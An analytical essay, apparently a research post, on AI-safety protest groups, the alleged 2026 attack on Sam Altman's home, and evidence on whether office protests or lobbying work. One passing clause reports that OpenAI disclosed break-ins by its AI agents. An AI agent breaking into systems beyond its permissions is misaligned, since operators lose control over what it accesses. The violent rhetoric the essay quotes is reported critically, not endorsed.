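This account fits what reporters saw in 2024, when the crowd pleaded with engineers but did not obstruct them. The rules are also sensible, because an employee walking past can't tell a joke about violence from a threat, and the police have no reason to intervene if the pavement is clear. But the rules cover what people do at a protest, and they would not have helped anyone identify Kirchner as a danger. He had publicly committed himself to nonviolence many times, and his friends believed him.

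Kirchner and other founders of Stop AI had met on PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform. The man accused of attacking Altman's home also had an account there.

### The attack of 10 April 2026

At about 4 a.m. on Friday 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Prosecutors say it was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. Less than an hour later he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair, and told security guards that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene. Nobody was hurt.

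The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint alleges that he threw the device at two neighbouring houses, both belonging to Altman. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Prosecutors also say he was carrying a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives. Fortune (2026) reported that he had written about "our impending extinction".

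Federal prosecutors accuse Moreno-Gama of trying to damage and destroy property with explosives and of possessing an unregistered firearm. The "firearm" is probably the Molotov cocktail, since the complaint quotes a legal definition that includes incendiary devices. In a separate state case, he pleaded not guilty on 5 May to charges including attempted murder and attempted arson.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", the Associated Press (2026) reported. She accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into attempted murder to win the support of a billionaire. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, replied that it was a "targeted attack on Mr. Altman" and that she would have acted the same for any San Franciscan, according to WTOP (2026). Courthouse News reported that Ward told the court he had started seeing a psychiatrist in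 February, two months before the attack, and that a prosecutor complained that most of the doctor's report she received was blacked out.

In June police were searching for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. She may have known nothing about the attack, and there is no report that police linked her to either protest group. Maxwell also reported that two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a hotel room registered to the suspect.

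The latest known hearing was on 8 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of a trial, but that his lawyers were not pursuing it for the time being. Ward said Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. It is unclear what happened at that hearing or whether either case has since been resolved.

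### The suspect's contact with PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none of them contained an explicit call to violence. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*, he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. On 3 December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

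Activists often say things like that, and most of them mean that people should come to a protest or write to a politician. The message looks sinister in hindsight, but a moderator could not reasonably have called the police about it.

His contact with Stop AI was shorter. The group says he introduced himself on its public forum several months before the attack and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting. According to a CNN report carried by KRDO, he had also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of an AI podcast. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare.

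Both groups condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said the group believes "everyone deserves to be safe, including Sam Altman and his loved ones". It also said Moreno-Gama had no role in the organisation and had attended none of its events. Holly Elmore told Goldman that the Discord server was global and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise. She was travelling to a peaceful demonstration in Washington when the attack happened, and said she felt "really smeared" by the connection.

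The denials are believable, and nobody has produced evidence against them. Almost anyone can join a public server, so an account there shows little more than an interest in the subject. Stop AI was right to tell him that he couldn't discuss violence, but its rule also drove him away, and after that nobody in the group could notice if he was getting worse. It would have been better to also ask him why he wanted to know. Stop AI has not said whether anyone asked.

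### How Altman and others reacted

After his gate was set on fire, Altman published a photograph of his family and said that the fear of AI was justified but that violence was not. OpenAI thanked the police and called "a robust debating of ideas" an important part of a healthy democracy.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. According to The Verge, PauseAI complained that "a handful of commentators" were using the attempted firebombing to make the whole AI safety movement look dangerous.

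People who share the fear of extinction from AI also quickly condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that such violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that it doesn't work: "Nothing hurts your cause more." He also mentioned a possible second attempt on Altman soon after the first.

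### Whether warnings of extinction invite violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, had warned about this since 2024. She complains that Elmore and others keep "raising the stakes about doom", and says that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can become radicalised without anyone telling them to hurt somebody. She does not accuse Elmore of calling for violence.

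Her fear is based on the idea that people who believe a company is about to kill everyone they love may give little weight to the ordinary reasons for restraint. Kirchner reasoned this way in an October 2024 podcast, when he defended nonviolent blockades by saying that a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". The same argument could justify far worse acts to someone who has stopped believing in nonviolence, as Kirchner allegedly had a year later.

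Weiss-Blatt's most damaging evidence is what Reichstadter wrote in September 2024: if people treated AGI developers in proportion to the danger they were creating, "many would have a bullet put through their head". This is not quite a call to shoot anyone, but PauseAI US would never have allowed it on a sign. It is also hard to reconcile with Stop AI's claim in April 2026 that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism". The group pointed out that it had removed both founders in 2025. However, Reichstadter still had some connection to the group, since he later spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference and was in handcuffs at the Anthropic protest that November.

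The groups and their defenders answer that the warning is sincere. That is surely true of most of them, but it doesn't address Weiss-Blatt's point, because a sincere warning can still push an unstable person towards violence. A better answer is that if AI might kill everyone, people need to know, even if somebody might react badly.

That defence covers the warning, but not everything Stop AI's members have said. Reichstadter wrote of OpenAI that "these people want to see you dead", and the group accused the company of "attempted murder". Nobody has any evidence that OpenAI's staff want to kill anyone. Activists can warn that the technology might cause human extinction without making such accusations, which seem much more likely than a probability estimate to make someone hate a particular person.

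Another reply is that the companies' leaders have said the same thing. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearMarkets, reports that Moreno-Gama's document quoted Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and his estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". If so, part of what frightened him came from Anthropic's chief executive. Tech Policy Press also argued that apocalyptic language, including the industry's, can feed violence.

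This is a good reply to anyone who blames only the protesters, but it doesn't show that the language is harmless. Amodei and Stop AI both describe the danger, but Amodei then explains why his company should keep building, while Stop AI says the company must be stopped. A frightened listener is more likely to act on Stop AI's message.

Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, gave this argument some support. He said the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers, turned to violence after people ignored their concerns about machinery. He also thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups like PauseAI.

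Neither case does much to support Sizemore's argument. Kirchner had more opportunity for nonviolent action than almost anyone, since he had co-founded a group devoted to it, but he reportedly lost patience with the movement's slow pace. Moreno-Gama could have gone to a PauseAI protest at any time in two years and apparently never did. However, both are cases in which an outlet failed. Someone who considered violence but joined a march instead would not appear in a police report, so nobody knows how many such people there are.

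The same problem affects the critics. If 100,000 people have taken the warning seriously and two of them turned violent, the rate would be one in 50,000. To learn whether the warning raised the risk, a researcher would need the rate among similar people who had never heard it, and no such figure exists. Some of those who turned violent might otherwise have done so for another cause. The killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, which Moreno-Gama reportedly had in mind, had nothing to do with human extinction.

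The two cases also differ greatly. Kirchner allegedly punched a fellow activist in a dispute about money, and he isn't known to have attacked anyone at an AI company. Moreno-Gama is accused of trying to kill a chief executive, but he was barely connected to either group, and his lawyer says he was psychotic. If she is right, the rhetoric was probably not the main cause. That would do little to ease Weiss-Blatt's concern, because she worries most about the rhetoric's effect on vulnerable people.

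Fear of AI probably influenced whom each man was angry with. It is much less certain whether that fear made either of them violent, and two cases are too few to tell.

### Security at the offices

During the lockdown in November 2025, OpenAI told employees to remove their badges when leaving the building and avoid wearing clothes with the company's logo. After the attack in April 2026, its offices stayed open, but the security team asked staff not to let anyone follow them through the doors and said there would be more police and guards around the building that day. OpenAI is not known to have announced any lasting security changes in response to either incident.

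There is also no sign that OpenAI or the police stopped lawful protests at the company's office. Hundreds of people marched from the office in July 2026, and smaller crowds gathered outside it in September and October. The court orders that kept Reichstadter and Kaufmyn away applied only to them and resulted from their blockades.

Lawful protesters probably lost some of their contact with staff. In 2023, the London campaigners had hoped to hand out leaflets and have friendly conversations with DeepMind's employees. Employees who have been told to hide their badges because an activist may want to hurt them are less likely to stop and talk, and protesters will find it harder to recognise them. Nobody has measured this effect, but it gives PauseAI US a practical reason to keep arranging its protests with each building's security team.

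In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) warned officials and companies against "over-securitising" legitimate concerns about technology, or treating them mainly as a security threat. The Lowy Institute similarly described PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of "genuine public concern, not extremism". Accepting this advice is in OpenAI's own interest, because some of the people who warned it about Kirchner in November 2025 belonged to the group that had chained its doors shut.

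## Evidence on whether the protests changed anything

A protest outside an AI company could have at least five kinds of effect, and each needs different evidence:

- The company changes a policy. The best evidence would be an internal document, or someone involved in the decision who says the protest mattered. A change that matches a demand nobody else was making is weaker evidence.
- An executive says something new. This has to go beyond what he was already saying before the protest.
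- Employees act, for example by signing a letter or resigning. They would have to name the protest as one of their reasons.
- Journalists report the protest and, ideally, explain the demand. A count of articles would show this.
- The public or lawmakers change their minds. Pollsters would need to question the same people before and after, and preferably compare them with people who had not heard of the protest.

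The same event often causes both a protest and the change that follows, so the protest may not have caused the change. OpenAI's Pentagon deal, for example, prompted the chalk protest but also angered customers and staff. Campaigners can also get the order of events wrong. Waging Nonviolence (2025) credits activists who rallied around Robert Williams, a Detroit man wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, with forcing cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. San Francisco banned its use by city agencies in May 2019, about eight months before police arrested Williams.

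### Turnout and the companies' answers

Even the size of a protest can be hard to establish. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and two other groups, Pull the Plug and Mad Youth Organise, marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in London. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a progress report by the group's director, Joseph Miller, puts turnout at about 300. Platformer reported that organisers claimed up to 500. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer who marched wrote of "thousands", which is almost certainly far too high, since organisers rarely undercount their own marches.

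In the table below, "silence" means that there is no known reply, either to the protesters or to reporters who covered the protest.

| Date | Place | Demand | Turnout, by source | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | No systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Foot: 2 | Silence |
| 24 May 2023 | University College London, where Altman was speaking | Stop trying to build AGI | Kahn: about half a dozen | Executive's remark: Altman talked to them for about a minute |
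| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | No military clients | VentureBeat: dozens | Silence |
| 22 February 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Shut down | No reliable count; Fox 11: 3 arrests | Legal or security action: OpenAI called the police |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Prompt and detailed safety reports | Business Insider: about 60 | Silence, then a press statement two months later, after the parliamentarians' letter |
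| September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop the race to AGI, or meet the hunger striker | 1 | Silence |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Promise a conditional pause | 2 | Silence |
| 28 February 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, London | A pause, and action on existing harms | *One year of PauseAI UK*: about 300; Platformer, citing organisers: up to 500; Extinction Rebellion UK: thousands | Silence |
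| 3 March 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | No surveillance or "robot war" | Platformer: about three dozen; Snappr News: 50 to 75 | Silence; a policy change had come the night before |
| 21 March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Promise a conditional pause | Campbell: dozens at Anthropic; organisers: about 200 | Silence |
| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Promise a conditional pause | Hunter: hundreds; Sloan: "low hundreds" | Silence |
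| 17 September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, then San Francisco City Hall | A pause imposed by the city | Torrez: about two dozen | Silence |
| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Freeze AI | KQED: about two dozen | Silence |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Ban recursive self-improvement | KQED: more than 100 | Legal or security action: police arrested at least four |

The companies usually said nothing, and larger crowds were no more likely to get a response than small ones. Altman was the only executive who came out to talk, and he did so for about six people. But silence doesn't prove that a protest had no effect. A company that changed a policy because of a protest would have good reason not to say so, since that would invite more protests.

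### Effects on companies, staff and the press

Google is the most promising case of a policy change. UK AISI got Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, but according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, Google let the institute test its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before its release. This came a couple of months after the parliamentarians' letter and was close to what PauseAI had asked for when it first planned its protest.

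There are other possible explanations. UK AISI had tested earlier generations of Gemini, so Google may simply have returned to its normal practice. Fortune had also been asking about government testing since April. Still, Google would probably be more careful after being embarrassed in TIME. If so, the letter and the reporter's questions were the main influences, and the June protest contributed by starting the campaign that led to the letter.

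The evidence that the protests influenced executives is weaker. In Davos, Hassabis answered "I think so" to a question that closely resembled the hunger strikers' request. The strikers deserve some credit if the interviewer got the idea from them, but nobody has reported that she did, and the idea of a joint pause had circulated since at least the open letter of March 2023.

AI company employees published their "Pacing the Frontier" statement less than three weeks after the July march, but the statement is not known to have mentioned the protests. OpenAI had also disclosed the break-ins by its agents in July, which would worry an engineer far more than a march would. The only direct accounts of protesters influencing staff are still Trazzi's own.

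Press coverage is much easier to attribute to the protests, because articles about a protest would not exist without it. Miller lists MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the publications that covered the London march. There is no known count of how many of these articles explained what the protesters wanted. Reporters had already confused the demands of the two hunger strikes, so wide coverage would not necessarily mean that many readers understood the protesters' demands.

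### Public opinion and lawmakers

Americans have become more hostile to AI. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 55% said that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Protests of a few hundred people are unlikely to have caused such a large shift, particularly since the growing fears were about jobs and education, which were not the protesters' main concern.

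Fear of losing control of AI may even have declined. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder, cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The protests may have slowed that decline, but they did not reverse it. The essay also cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. That is encouraging for PauseAI, although someone can want slower development without wanting a pause or liking the people who demand one.

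*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. AI improved enormously over those years, and many other organisations were lobbying Congress, so the increase is weak evidence that the protests had an effect.

The link is more direct in Britain. PauseAI UK proposed and helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Several MPs who had signed the letter to Hassabis spoke. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* asked how many MPs had used the drafts, and recalled Miller telling him that only one or two MPs had come to the group's film screening in Parliament that October. This work was lobbying. The June protest probably helped the group find volunteers for it, but the group could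 have emailed MPs without holding a protest.

### Research on disruptive protest

Social scientists have tested how people react to protests about climate change, animal rights and other causes. They agree that disruptive groups make themselves unpopular, but disagree about whether this hurts the cause or other groups that support it.

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. Participants were less supportive of movements that used extreme actions such as blocking highways or vandalising property. They thought these actions were immoral, felt less emotional connection to the activists and identified with them less. In five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of the cause itself. The dilemma is that the same actions may also attract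 attention and put pressure on institutions.

A larger experiment in France is more relevant to office protests. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested how 8,001 people, a representative sample of French citizens, reacted to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a transport blockade and damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies, with larger drops for more extreme actions.

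Two other studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, found that extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not against climate action (Anthropocene Magazine, *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025). The French experiment had more than ten times as many participants as these two combined, so it was much more likely to detect a small loss of support.

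People learn about protests mostly from the news. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a British trial that used 100 real news articles about disruptive protests. The 2,573 people who had just read one treated the environment as a more important issue than the 649 who had not. This supports the activists' claim that disruption gets people thinking about a subject, at least briefly.

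A disruptive group might also help its more moderate allies by making them look reasonable, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about an activist group that used either peaceful or radical tactics, then all read the same description of a second, moderate group. In the climate experiment, the radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group was 73.15 out of 100 among people who read about the radical activists, compared with 69.31 among those who read about peaceful ones.

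That difference is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each set of readers, the one who had read about the radicals would support the moderate group more strongly about 54% of the time. The effect in the animal rights experiment was about the same size. In that experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost roughly four times as much support as the moderate group gained.

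Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge made a contrast more likely. The French experiment tested for the same benefit to a moderate group and found none.

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real campaign. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. A United Nations climate conference was under way at the same time and may explain part of the rise. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil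 was not linked to greater support for climate policies.

### Whether Stop AI helps or harms PauseAI

None of these studies was about AI, and there is no known experiment on how people react to AI protesters. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could describe a lawful march at OpenAI to some participants and a protest that chained the door to others, then ask both groups about pausing AI development.

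Stop AI's tactics probably make it unpopular. YouGov's *Protests* (2026), a survey of 1,140 American adults about protest in general, found that 82% consider marches or rallies always or usually acceptable, and 69% consider picketing so. Only 18% accept protesters locking themselves to structures, and 12% accept blocking traffic. Since 67% accept sit-ins, many Americans might have tolerated Stop AI's members sitting outside OpenAI's doors if the doors had not been chained shut.

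PauseAI is less likely to benefit from the contrast, because people have to know about both groups to compare them. After the motorway protests, 92% of those surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only one news outlet came to the press conference before Stop AI's first trial. The radical activists in the experiments also did much worse things than chain a door.

Stop AI's more extreme demand, a permanent ban, probably doesn't help PauseAI. Simpson and colleagues varied one group's aims as well as its tactics, and radical aims had no significant effect on support for a more moderate group. If that result applies to AI, hearing Stop AI's demand will not make a pause seem more reasonable.

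The two groups are also easy to confuse. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or turn into harm if a movement's opponents convince the public that its moderates and radicals are one group. Something like this happened after the attack on Altman's home, when some commentators blamed the whole AI safety movement. PauseAI US is therefore wise to keep saying that it has never worked with Stop AI, since being associated with Stop AI would help it little and could hurt it badly if someone else turns violent.

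All of these studies measured the opinions of the general public. Engineers who have to get past a blockade to get to work might react quite differently, and nobody has studied their reactions.

### Office protests or lobbying

Activists disagree about what an office protest is for. Trazzi wants it to put pressure on the company. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he said that a brief PauseAI protest he had attended was too easy to ignore, and that you pressure a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, said "I don't think that the pressure on companies will ever work", according to Future Humanism, which reports that the marches are aimed at politicians.

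The table mostly supports Fournes. Fourteen protests produced a minute of conversation, a press statement and a great deal of silence.

If politicians are the real audience, a protest is useful mainly for publicity and recruitment. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that a movement has to exist before a crisis makes politicians willing to act, because nobody can build one in the few weeks when they are listening. The argument is sensible but hard to test before the crisis comes.

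PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. A commenter put the group's turnout in late 2023 at about 20 and pointed out that Pull the Plug's supporters made up about half of the 300 people counted at the February 2026 march. Growth from 20 to 300 in 27 months means doubling about every seven months, but growth from 20 to 150 means doubling about every nine. That is still fast, though the estimate is based on very few protests. *One year of PauseAI UK* also says that progress in AI will be the main cause of the group's growth, so bigger crowds would not show that its earlier protests had worked.

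Protests at offices may alienate employees who would otherwise help. There is little evidence either way, but three years of protests evidently did not prevent more than 1,200 employees from asking for help with a slowdown. Blockades and threats are more likely than polite marches to put staff off.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues more broadly in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that protesters will damage the credibility of experts who are negotiating with governments. He says few politicians know much about AI safety, so they will judge the whole field by its most visible and extreme members. He accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly separate, but he thinks shared funding makes that unlikely in AI safety.

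Leicht also fears that politicians will dismiss genuine public concern if they learn that funders paid to organise it. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a ban on state AI laws, partly, he thinks, because the opposition looked authentic.

Leicht also makes the good point that the right policy changes as the technology does, but a popular movement finds it hard to change its demands. One of his examples is the old demand for a pause at GPT-4's level. The conditional pause avoids this problem because it doesn't specify a model.

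Lobbying has produced more visible results than the protests. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that about three full-time staff at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded 125 British parliamentarians in sixteen months to sign a statement. The signatories recognised the risk of extinction from AI and called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. PauseAI UK's letter gained 60 names in about two months, but its signatories only criticised one company's reporting.

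A signature does not change the law, and governments can undo what lobbyists achieve. Transformer notes that Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and that the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. Supporters of a mass movement argue that politicians would find such reversals harder if voters were watching. That is a reason to have a movement as well as lobbyists, but the movement would not necessarily have to protest outside company offices.

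### Broad coalitions and a single demand

Many more people worry about their jobs and electricity bills than about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a trial that Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, ran in March 2026. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14.

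The essay also compares the 300 people at the London march with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, where more than 1,800 signatures stopped a proposed data centre. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and a town can refuse permission for a building but not for a frontier model. Still, by the essay's count, more than 800 community groups are organising against data centres in the United States, and campaigners for a pause have nothing on that scale.

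One option is to join forces with other groups, as PauseAI UK did with Pull the Plug. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works in AI, told Transformer that such an alliance would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem, citing arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Leicht expects the more popular causes to take over such an alliance.

A broad coalition can also drive away people who, like Sloan, came to support one clear request. An executive can answer a single request with yes or no, but can respond to ten complaints by addressing the easiest and ignoring the rest.

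People with different motives can still unite behind one demand. Leicht himself mentions the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which brought together voters with very different complaints because they all wanted the same thing. PauseAI US similarly welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its proposed solutions. Miller thinks the name PauseAI helps because it makes the main demand hard to weaken.

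The harder problem is keeping such allies once companies start to meet their demands. In March 2026, Platformer reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the new electricity generation their data centres need. The pledge has no penalties. If the companies keep it, people who joined because of their electricity bills will have less reason to march, and the companies can go on training frontier models as fast as before.
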